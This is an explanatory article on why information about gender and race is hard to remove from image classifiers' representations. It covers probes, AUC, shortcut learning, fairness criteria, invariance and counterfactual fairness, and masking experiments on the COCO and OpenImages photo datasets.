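# Removing features linked to protected attributes from vision models: why it is hard and what partly works

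## What a vision model learns and how its features are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "bicycle", "nurse" or "pneumonia". Its developers collect many pictures whose labels they already know, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match those labels, so nobody writes the rules it uses. When the pictures show people, the program also learns cues to their gender, race or age, because these often correlate with the labels. Gender, race and age are protected attributes, meaning characteristics for which people should not be treated unfairly. Researchers have tried to remove these cues at every stage, from the photographs to the finished predictions, and have found it difficult. Much of the difficulty comes from how the program stores what it has learned.

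### From photograph to prediction

ResNet-50 is a neural network that has been widely used in vision research for years. It takes in a colour photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and passes on the sums, usually after setting the negative ones to zero. In later layers, the grid has fewer positions but more numbers for each position. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the sizes as 28 by 28 positions with 512 numbers each partway through, then 14 by 14 with 1,024, and 7 by 7 with 2,048 at the end.

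The network averages over those last 49 places, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph. This list is the representation, or embedding. (MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, uses the word for the mapping from raw data to a compact encoding; here it means the encoding itself.) The final prediction layer does something very simple with it. For each possible label it holds one weight per number, and computes

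score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b,

where the h's are the representation and b is a constant. With the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that comes to a little over two million weights. A last formula, the softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Nothing in this design concerns people. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images Based on Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same network to the Andromeda galaxy.

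Training sets the network's weights, which determine what it responds to. The weights start out random. The training program repeatedly shows the network a batch of pictures, computes a loss (a number that is large when the network gave the correct labels low probabilities), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A frozen model's weights no longer change. Fine-tuning a model means resuming its training on new data, usually a smaller set for a narrower job. The most common way to reuse a model, according to the Keras developer guide *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, is to freeze the layers of a trained one, put a few new layers on top and train only those.

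Much current work follows this recipe with very large models. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta built one such model, DINOv3 (*DINOv3*, 2025), which has seven billion weights and learned from images without human labels. They intend one frozen copy to serve many tasks. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tested this approach on seven sets of chest X-rays. The frozen model turned each X-ray into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers trained only a small "head" of about 2.1 million weights on top. Someone who works this way controls roughly 0.03% of the weights and inherits whatever the rest encode about a patient's sex or ancestry.

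### No column to delete

A bank that predicts loan repayment from a spreadsheet can drop the column headed "gender", though this turns out to be a weak remedy. The 2,048 numbers of an image representation have no headings. Training favours any combination of numbers that lowers the loss, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard networks do not require their intermediate representations to make sense to a human. After training, a researcher can look at which pictures make a given number large, and sometimes those pictures have something recognisable in common. But a feature here means any property of the image that the numbers respond to, whether or not people have a word for it, and it need not correspond to a single number.

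Information about gender can easily be spread over hundreds of the numbers in a representation. The *Classification* chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrates this with web browsing. A visit to pinterest.com is only slightly more likely to come from a woman, but a browsing history with many such weak hints allows a good guess. Suppose each number in a representation is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher for one of two equally large groups, and that the numbers vary independently along bell curves. The best guess from a single number is then right 54% of the time. From 100 numbers it is right 84% of the time, and from 400 about 98%. Deleting any 20 of those 400 lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy rises more slowly in real representations because their numbers carry overlapping information, but the calculation shows why removing a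 few suspicious numbers may achieve little.

Even in the bank's spreadsheet, other columns can stand in for the missing protected attribute. These columns are called proxies, which are features that help predict the attribute without being the attribute itself. A US zip code, for example, is a proxy for race. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment history reads "nurse". The lender can infer that the applicant is probably a woman, but also has good reason to consider employment history, so removing it makes the decision worse.

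For photographs, the closest equivalent to dropping a protected attribute's column from a table is to blur the faces or remove the people altogether. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey of the field, mentions both, but notes that many tasks, such as recognising what someone is doing, require the person to be visible.

### Probes, and how to score them

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's representation, without changing that other model. It can test whether the 2,048 numbers encode gender even if nobody can see this by eye. A researcher runs thousands of photographs with gender labels through the frozen network, trains the probe on some of the resulting representations, and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum, as the final prediction layer does. Alain and Bengio, who introduced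 the tool under this name, compared probes to thermometers that can be inserted into a network at many depths. Researchers still use probes routinely. For example, *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) tests its frozen network with a single linear layer trained to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

In ResNet-50, a linear probe for those same 1,000 classes gets 99% of pictures wrong when it works from the raw pixels. Its error falls almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block of layers. The layers make information about the objects easier for a linear probe to use, but it is mathematically impossible for them to add any, because each layer receives only the output of the one before. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the same file printed out as computer code. The printout contains at least as much information as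 the picture, but a person looking at it would not recognize the lion.

Although a successful probe shows that an attribute can be read from a model's features, a failed linear probe does not prove that the attribute is gone. The features may still encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up but a more flexible probe could.

Probes can also detect a property that the training data did not link to any label. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise ten kinds of object using only colour pictures, so it could not have learned to associate colour or greyscale with particular objects. A linear probe on its representation could still tell colour pictures from greyscale ones 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. The classifier had picked up the distinction as a by-product of learning to recognise objects. The researchers stress that colour is a much simpler property than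 gender, but the result casts doubt on the idea that skewed training data are the only reason representations carry information about the people in a picture.

Plain accuracy can be a misleading score for probes. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, in which 69.2% of the pictures with a gender label are labeled "male". A probe that always answers "male" would be right 69.2% of the time on those pictures without having learned anything. Researchers therefore often use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

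Suppose a probe for "female" scores five photographs. The three labeled "female" get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two labeled "male" get 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a photograph labeled "female" with one labeled "male", and the "female" one scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, which here is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average and a perfect probe gives 1, regardless of how many photographs each group has. (Many papers write these as 50% and 100%.) AUC can pick up very faint cues. Meister and colleagues got above 0.5 using only the average red, green and blue of each picture. They also warn that AUC doesn't measure fairness. It measures how well a score separates two groups, not whether any harm follows.

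### When a model leans on the wrong thing

Harm becomes more likely once the model's predictions depend on such a cue. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so elsewhere. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned the corners. They also describe a real pneumonia detector that did well at some hospitals and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

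*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data in which an irrelevant feature occurs together with the label. It becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Some spurious correlations come from the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Others come from how people gathered the pictures, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection can remove the correlation with the signature, but removing the one with water requires deliberately photographing waterbirds on land.

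Models learn shortcuts because a label gives the right answer without the reason for it. Labeling a training picture "waterbird" does not indicate whether the label is based on the beak or the lake. If the lake is easier to detect, or less noisy, the model tends to learn to rely on the lake.

A proxy is a feature that predicts the protected attribute, while a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may fail on other data. A feature can be both. If most of the people on sports fields in a dataset are men, a grassy field is a proxy for gender. It is also a shortcut if the model tags people as "athlete" whenever it detects grass.

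### Two definitions of equal treatment

Whether a model treats groups equally depends on the definition of equal treatment. The two that matter most here are independence, which many papers call demographic parity, and separation, or equalized odds. Independence requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Separation requires this only among cases with the same true label, so that error rates match across groups. *Classification* writes independence as R ⊥ A and separation as R ⊥ A | Y, where R is the model's output, A is the group and Y is the true label.

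Suppose a model screens chest X-rays from 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, for an illness that is more common in group A.

| Group | Ill | Ill and flagged | Healthy | Healthy and flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 of 100 |
| B | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 16 (20%) | 32 of 100 |

Separation holds because the model flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both groups. Independence fails because it flags half of group A but only 32% of group B. To satisfy independence without changing the flags in group A, the model would have to flag 18 more people in group B. Only four ill people there are unflagged, so at least 14 of the 18 would be healthy, and the share of healthy people flagged would rise from 20% to at least 37.5%. When illness rates differ between groups, a model can meet both criteria only if it flags ill and healthy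 people equally often, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

Both definitions can mislead if applied without thought. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. This satisfies independence, yet the carelessly chosen group will soon have a poor track record. Separation assumes that the label used as ground truth is sound, which is a mistake if the label itself records an old injustice.

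### Hiding the attribute or using it

There are two broad strategies for meeting such requirements, both named after terms in *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011). One is "fairness through blindness", which means ignoring the protected attribute in the hope that a model without access to it cannot discriminate. Dwork and her co-authors listed ways to discriminate despite blindness in a "catalog of evils". They argued that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because his list of friends can reveal it. They called this a redundant encoding, a second copy of the attribute that may exist without anyone knowing. In vision, blindness includes blurring faces as well as more elaborate attempts to train a network so that a probe cannot read the attribute from its representation.

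They instead proposed a stricter form of awareness than the later use of the word suggests. It starts from a public measure of how different two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and requires that similar people have similar chances. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's must lie between 60% and 80%. They admitted that the hard part is agreeing on the measure. Vision researchers now mostly use "awareness" more loosely. Wang and colleagues use it for any method that first records the attribute explicitly and then corrects for it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a well-known correction of this type, which adjusts a finished predictor's decisions using each person's group.

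Awareness requires knowing who belongs to which group. In practice blindness usually does too, because a developer who wants to train gender out of a representation, or check that it is gone, needs photographs with gender labels. Those labels are poor. Most image datasets record an annotator's impression of gender, in two categories, rather than how people describe themselves. For COCO, researchers derive gender from captions that strangers wrote. Meister and colleagues, who relied on these labels, acknowledge that the setup lends legitimacy to a binary that can harm trans and non-binary people.

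Race labels usually sort people into a few categories. The US Census Bureau's "Asian alone" code, for example, groups people of Indian, Japanese and Filipino descent together.

A probe for "gender" measures how well a representation predicts the gender that annotators perceived. If the probe fails, only that perceived gender has been hidden. A model can also have equal error rates across all the labeled categories and still perform poorly for a subgroup within one of them, or for people who fit none of them, and nobody could detect this from the dataset.

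## When a feature correlated with a protected attribute counts as biased

Encoding a protected attribute, using it, and harming someone by using it are different things. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as encoding an attribute if a probe can infer it from the representation with better than chance accuracy. The model uses the attribute if its predictions depend on it. That use harms someone if it leaves them unfairly worse off, for example because the model missed their illness. A model can encode an attribute without using it, or use it without harming anybody, so a probe that infers perceived gender from a network's representation is not enough to show that the network is biased. A model can also perform badly for a group without using the attribute that defines the group.

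### Encoding does not prove use

Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists apparently cannot do. Obvious explanations, such as body-mass index, did not account for this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the image models scored 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients with similar body-mass index. A probe could also predict race from models trained only to detect disease, and Gichoya and colleagues concluded that such models risk relying on race.

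Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, questioned that last step. They ran the same kind of probe on two networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays. One had trained only on the everyday photographs of ImageNet, and the other had random weights and no training at all. These are the AUCs for telling each racial group from the other two in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays:

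| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs scored as well as the disease detectors, so the score cannot show that learning to detect disease caused a network to encode race. If predicting race better than chance is enough to count as encoding it, then even a random scrambling of an X-ray encodes race.

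A model can encode something irrelevant to its task. Suppose a model describes each point on a sheet of paper by two numbers, and the point's colour depends on their sum and its shape on their difference. A model that sorts by colour needs both numbers, so a probe can read the shape from them perfectly, even though the model doesn't use shape to sort. Glocker and colleagues therefore say that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute. Petersen and colleagues add that even the word "encodes" can mislead, because a probe might guess the group from a representation that contains only signs of disease, if those signs are more common in one group than in another.

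To check whether the disease detector used race, Glocker and colleagues plotted its representations along the directions in which they varied most. The plots showed clear differences by disease but not by race. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warned that such plots can miss weak links, and some of their statistical tests suggested there might be one.

They also found that, among patients who had something wrong, the model labelled 23% of Black patients "no finding", against 20% of White and Asian patients. That difference disappeared when they resampled the test set so that the groups matched in age and disease rates. The model also caught fewer cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients (71%) than in White (77%) or Asian patients (78%), and a similar gap remained after resampling. Missing more of these cases harms Black patients,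 but nobody has shown that the model's use of race causes the gap.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured more directly how much a classifier uses patient characteristics. They took the frozen representations of 230,697 chest X-rays and subtracted the part linearly predictable from a given characteristic. Then they retrained a linear classifier on the remainder and recorded how far its AUC for detecting disease fell. A probe could predict sex from the original representations with an AUC of 0.94, yet removing sex lowered the disease AUC by less than 0.001. For race (Black versus White), the figures were 0.83 and 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.77, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.018, the most of all 24 characteristics. The drop depended mainly on how strongly a characteristic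 was associated with the condition being detected. This method only captures linear use. A more flexible probe could still predict race from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might have used it.

### Four hard cases

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for highlighting the parts of a picture that drive a prediction, and tested it on a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training pictures were the top 250 image-search results for each profession. The highlights fell on faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the pictures were rebalanced and the network retrained, its accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. The original network had encoded and used hairstyle, a sign of gender that has no bearing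 on whether someone is a doctor, and its predictions were worse as a result.

Turning this verdict into a general rule is harder. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020), which also studied a doctor-nurse classifier, counts a focus on the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear as biased, and a focus on clothing or a stethoscope as unbiased. But clothing is often a proxy for gender too. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of models that match pictures with text, judges bias by the models' output instead. It retrieves the faces that best match a job title and treats the model as unbiased for that job if those faces are spread evenly across groups.

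A kitchen is real evidence that someone is cooking, but if most of the people in a dataset's kitchens are women, it is also a proxy for gender. Suppose 90% of the women cooking in a set of photographs are in a kitchen, but only 60% of the men are, because the rest are at a barbecue. A model that tags "cooking" whenever it detects a kitchen finds 90% of the women and 60% of the men. This violates separation, although the model may never have responded to a person at all. The remedy is to train it on more pictures of outdoor cooking. If a different model tags a woman in a kitchen more readily than a man in the same kitchen, the problem is the influence of gender itself. Removing every feature that correlates with gender would treat both models the same way and discard the kitchen as evidence of cooking.

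**Skin tone and melanoma.** Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is much more common in people with pale skin. A melanoma classifier has to respond to pigment, which includes skin tone. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports that a network could tell lighter from darker skin types with an AUC of 0.89 in one collection of dermatology photographs. A classifier may need this information to judge how far a mole differs from the skin around it. But it could also use the information to predict that anyone with dark skin probably doesn't have melanoma, which would usually be right but could be fatal for dark-skinned patients who do. A probe cannot distinguish between these two uses of skin tone.

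In a chest X-ray, breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lower lungs, which makes women's scans harder for human radiologists to read as well (*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, 2024). If this shadow also explained why some models do worse on women, deleting information about sex from the representation would not help, because the shadow would still obscure the lower lungs.

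But Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found little support for this explanation. They cut off the lower two fifths of every X-ray so that no breasts were visible. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap between them remained. For collapsed lungs, models did better on men in one dataset and better on women in another, which anatomy can hardly explain. The gap was large only when they tested on the first dataset, whichever dataset the model had trained on. They suspect the cause is in how people collected or labelled the data but had not identified it, so a developer who removed breast tissue as the "biased feature" would probably have removed the wrong thing.

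Jones and Glocker argue that statistics alone cannot settle such cases, and that someone who knows the field has to decide which causal routes from the attribute to the label are fair. They give three medical examples of unfair routes. Clinics in different places may scan patients at different stages of an illness. One racial group may be ill more often because it has worse access to care. Software that extracts labels from written reports may make more mistakes in some languages. Each may call for a different remedy.

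### The argument for removal

It would be much simpler to remove the information and skip these judgements. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Unfair treatment requires information about the protected attribute.
2. A representation without that information cannot support unfair treatment.
3. The information can be removed.
4. Removing it costs little.

This section tests premises 1 and 2, and later sections test premises 3 and 4.

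The best reason to take the argument seriously is that a model that encodes an attribute has the capacity to discriminate, which Petersen and colleagues grant even though they reject the argument. This capacity matters because the developer of a frozen model does not control what other people train on top of it. Those people may discriminate on purpose, or by accident if their data reflect an old injustice and the representation makes it easy to tell the groups apart. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a way to check for this by comparing how strongly models encode an attribute with how fair they are. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that encoding is associated with fairness gaps.

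Jones and Glocker show how the accident can happen. Write x for the image, y for the label and a for the group. A model that has fitted its training data well then predicts

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x).

The last factor measures how well the image reveals the group. Suppose a sign on an X-ray always means disease, but the training data wrongly list a quarter of group B's ill patients as healthy. For patients with this sign, a model that can distinguish the groups will predict a 100% chance of disease in group A and 75% in group B. If the model cannot distinguish them, and the groups are equally large and equally often ill, it will predict 87.5% for both. A clinic that treats everyone above 80% would treat all patients with the sign if it used the second model, but only those in group A if it used the first.

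Their experiments largely fit this picture. In eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, they mislabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Accuracy did not fall significantly for either group when a classifier's AUC for telling the groups apart was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy fell mostly for the mislabelled group. Methods that hide the attribute helped the disadvantaged group when the groups were easy to tell apart, but otherwise made results substantially worse for both groups. The models were tested on unbiased data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that such methods are limited when new data resemble the training data, including its biases.

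### Can a model be unfair without the information?

Premise 1 is true in the narrow sense that a model unable to tell two groups apart cannot apply a different rule to each. But it can still apply a single rule, like the kitchen rule, that works badly for one of them.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in X-ray models. Across nine models, the AUC for detecting disease differed by an average of 0.069 between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups. In the six models where they subtracted race from the representation, the gap only fell from 0.071 to 0.070. Some of the gap may be noise, because the smaller groups had few images and the groups' average AUCs were close together. But linear information about race was not the main cause of the gap in these linear classifiers.

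A network can encode a protected attribute more strongly even as its predictions become less disparate. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict labels such as "attractive" from photographs of celebrities' faces. To push the networks towards demographic parity, they added a penalty for giving men and women different shares of positive predictions. As they raised the penalty, a linear probe predicted gender from the representation more accurately, reaching 98%. Accuracy also rose with the penalty in almost all of the 72 combinations of label and protected attribute they tested.

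The networks had apparently reached parity by detecting gender and using different cutoffs for men and women. To check, the researchers closely imitated one such network by adding a gender score to an ordinary prediction. They then replaced each person's gender score with the typical score of the other gender. In the network nearest to parity, this changed about 30% of decisions, compared with roughly 7% when they retrained from a different random start. The researchers think using different cutoffs is likely to be unlawful in many US settings, since employers there are not allowed to set them by gender.

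Forcing parity on a model that can only partially detect gender causes a different problem. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes a hypothetical company that had hired purely on experience, where men averaged 11 years and women 5. A new rule, trained to hire both at nearly equal rates without access to gender, learned to favor long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men. An employer who knew each applicant's gender could have lowered the experience requirement equally for all the women.

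All of these models retained some of the information. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their result to hold for methods that remove the attribute from the representation itself, at least in the final layer. So their experiment does not refute premise 2.

### What happens when groups must look alike

Petersen and colleagues test premise 2 by supposing that the removal has worked, in either of two senses. One is marginal invariance, which means that the representation Z has the same distribution in every group, or Z ⊥ A, where A is the group. No probe can then predict the group from Z better than by guessing. The model computes its predictions from Z alone, so they also have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity.

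This guarantee is real, but it often covers the wrong property. As the earlier screening example showed, demographic parity forces mistakes when disease rates differ between groups. Even a perfect classifier then violates marginal invariance, and a theorem gives a lower bound on the errors caused by enforcing it.

Class-conditional invariance, Z ⊥ A | Y, avoids this. It requires representations to match across groups only among patients with the same true label Y, such as those who are ill or those who are healthy. This implies separation, and therefore equal error rates. But the representation can still carry information about group membership. If half of group A and a fifth of an equally large group B are ill, someone whose representation clearly indicates illness has a 71% chance of belonging to group A.

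It also conflicts with calibration, the requirement that a given risk score correspond to the same risk in every group. In the screening example, error rates were equal, but 40 of the 50 flagged patients in group A were ill, compared with only 16 of the 32 in group B. Petersen and colleagues point out that developers can equalise error rates directly, without also matching the whole distribution of risk scores.

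Both versions have a deeper problem because one label can cover very different patients. Suppose that of 100 ill patients in group A, 70 have a mild form and 30 a severe one, and that in group B the numbers are reversed. An invariant representation must have the same mix in both groups. It could represent 40 of group B's severe patients the same way as group A's mild patients, but the model would then give them the same risk score as people who are much less ill. It could instead represent 40 of group A's mild patients as severe, or stop distinguishing severity altogether.

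The first two of these solutions require the network to treat equally ill patients differently depending on their group, so its earlier layers must detect the group to remove it from the final representation. A probe on that representation will not find the unequal treatment. Premise 2 is therefore false for individuals, although it does guarantee equal statistics for groups.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A model can encode an attribute without using it, and can have equal error rates while encoding it, whereas an invariant model may still treat similar patients differently. They suggest that encoding may even help, because a model could learn the disease-relevant aspects of sex or ancestry as matters of degree. This might serve mixed-race or non-binary patients better than fixed categories do, though they call this view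 idealised. They also allow that milder methods, which only discourage needlessly strong encoding, may prove useful.

### The same person with another attribute

People usually fear that a patient would have received a different answer had they belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) formalized this concern in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if, for each individual, it would have had the same distribution had that individual's protected attribute been different and everything the attribute does not influence stayed the same.

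Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what. One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. People of a certain race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a simple version, let U be aggressiveness, let A be 1 for that race and 0 otherwise, and let the liking for red be X = U + A. The true accident risk is U. Take a driver with X = 1 and A = 1. The calculation has three steps:

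1. Infer the hidden cause from what is known: U = 1 − 1 = 0.
2. Change the attribute: set A to 0.
3. Recompute the rest: X falls to 0.

If the price depends on X alone, it falls from 1 to 0 when only race changes, so it is unfair. If the price depends on X − A, it stays at 0. In this example, the insurer has to know the driver's race to charge a fair price, so removing that information creates the unfairness.

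Kusner and colleagues proved that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the attribute does not influence. In pictures of people, very little may meet that condition. Birth sex affects torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and how some diseases appear on a chest X-ray. Changing all of these to make a "male version" of a woman's X-ray produces a typical man's X-ray. Making a model give the same prediction despite the whole change leads back to separation and to the drawbacks of class-conditional invariance. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), criticise the implicit assumption that a person's other features stay the same when their social category changes.

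Current image generators can add stereotypes when asked to change a protected attribute in a face. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two commercial models to make artificial faces look, for instance, "Hispanic and gay" or "White and straight". Sexual orientation has no correct appearance, so a neutral edit would have left the "gay" and "straight" pictures indistinguishable. Classifiers told them apart with 83% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% to 53% for two sets requested with the same orientation. A fairness test built on such pairs would partly measure how a model responds to the generator's stereotypes.

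A developer could instead require the model to ignore some causal paths from the protected attribute and allow it to use others. For example, the model might have to ignore the shape of the torso but not the way a disease appears. Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had done this for medical images. The approach usually requires data on every variable in the causal diagram, and the result depends on how accurate the diagram is.

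## Where images carry signs of gender and race

Premise 3 of the argument for removal was that information about a protected attribute can be removed. The obvious approach is to edit the image before it reaches a network, by blurring faces, painting over people or cropping out their surroundings. Each of these edits works only if the cues to the attribute are confined to a few known places.

### Covering up parts of a photograph

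Meister and colleagues tested that assumption on COCO and on OpenImages, another large collection of everyday photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish photographs labelled "female" from those labelled "male". Then they altered every photograph in the same way, such as by painting over the person, and trained and tested the network again on the altered versions. An AUC clearly above 50% means that the altered photographs still contain a cue that correlates with the gender label. They call such a cue a "gender artifact" because it may come from how the pictures were collected and have little to do with how the people in them present themselves.

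These are their results for COCO:

| What the classifier gets | What is gone | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | Nothing | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | The surroundings | 92.7% |
| The photograph with the face covered | The face | 92.0% |
| The surroundings, with a person-shaped hole | Everything inside the person's outline | 79.6% |
| A list of the annotated objects | Every pixel | 75.4% |
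| A white silhouette on black | The surroundings, and everything inside the outline | 74.8% |
| The surroundings, with a rectangle over the person | The person and the outline | 70.8% |
| 17 points marking the body's position | Everything except pose, size and place | 64.8% |
| A white rectangle on black where the person was | Everything except size and place | 58.0% |
| Ten randomly chosen entries from the object list | Every pixel and the other 70 kinds of object | 58.0% |
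| The average red, green and blue | Everything except overall colour | 58.0% |

The rows for objects and colours come from logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, because the input for those rows is only a short list of numbers.

Covering the face lowers the score by 1.4 points. There is little reason to expect blurring to lower it further, since a blurred face shows at least as much as a covered one. Hair, clothes and build are still visible, and a network that can use them gains little from seeing the face.

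The silhouette removes skin, hair colour and clothing details, but it keeps the outline of a skirt or long hair. The 17 body points remove the outline too, leaving mostly pose. The poses that the network scored as most "male" were small and in motion, while the most "female" ones were large and standing still. When the researchers scaled all the poses to the same size and centred them, the AUC fell to 58.0%.

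A person's size in the picture is by itself a cue to gender. People labelled "female" fill 18% of the picture on average and people labelled "male" 13%, apparently because the women were more often photographed close up and the men from across a sports field. A plain white rectangle preserves this difference, which explains its score. The position of the rectangle's centre is almost useless by itself (51.5%).

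Painting over the people doesn't remove all signs of gender, because the shape of the mask can reveal it. A mask that follows the body closely leaves a silhouette, and the network still scores 79.6% at predicting gender. A rectangle hides the silhouette and lowers the score to 70.8%, but still shows how large the person was. In OpenImages, the network scores 63.1% on the photograph with a rectangle over the person and 62.2% on the rectangle alone, so the surroundings may add very little there. They clearly add something in COCO, where the network associated city streets with "female" and athletic scenes with "male" even when the person was covered.

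Colour can also carry signs of gender. The researchers shrank the pictures step by step, and at 28 by 28 pixels a network scored 51.9% on greyscale pictures, close to guessing, but still reached 61.9% with colour. The researchers think this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with fairly light skin.

To check whether the experiment's setup caused this result, they repeated it with equal numbers of both labels, and no result moved by more than about two points. They also started from a network first trained on images without people, which reached 89.9% on whole photographs and 68.6% with the person covered.

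### Why a list of objects runs out

COCO's annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object appear in each picture. For the classifier that used this record, the objects that counted most towards "male" included skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those that counted most towards "female" included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears. These objects seem like the first candidates for removal.

Meister and colleagues repeatedly removed the objects with the most extreme weights and retrained the classifier on the rest. Its AUC fell faster than when they removed objects at random, but it stayed above 50%, which is chance level. The signal is fairly concentrated, since the 14 most gendered objects alone give an AUC of 72.1%. But 30 objects picked at random give 66.8%, and ten give 58.0%, even though no one would consider most objects in a random ten gendered. As with the browsing history described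 earlier, a classifier can combine many weak hints to predict gender.

The list is also hard to guess in advance. In OpenImages, bathtubs and tiaras were among the objects most strongly associated with "male", and shotguns and ambulances were among those associated with "female". Some of these associations are probably noise from rare objects, but a developer relying on intuition would have guessed the opposite for tiaras and shotguns.

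If the cues were specific to one dataset, collecting pictures differently might avoid them. To test this, the researchers trained the network on either COCO or OpenImages and tested it on the other. On whole photographs, the COCO network scored 91.2% on OpenImages, higher than the network trained on OpenImages itself (81.2%). The OpenImages network scored 76.4% on COCO. With a rectangle over the person, the COCO network's score fell from 70.7% on COCO to 60.7% on OpenImages, and the OpenImages network's score fell from 63.3% on OpenImages to 57.9% on COCO. A good part of the signal around the person is therefore specific to a dataset, but some of it carries over.

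### What a debiasing method deleted

An automatic method might find cues that people overlook. Meister and colleagues examined one in which a network learns to black out the parts of a picture that a second network can use to predict gender. Of the pixels it blacked out, 76.8% were in the background and 23.2% were on people.

Most of a COCO photograph is background, so deleting pixels at random would probably have taken more than 80% of them from there, which makes the second number less bad than it sounds. This method deleted a larger share of the pixels showing people than of the background pixels. The more important figure is the share of the background it deleted, which averaged 20.4% and varied widely between pictures.

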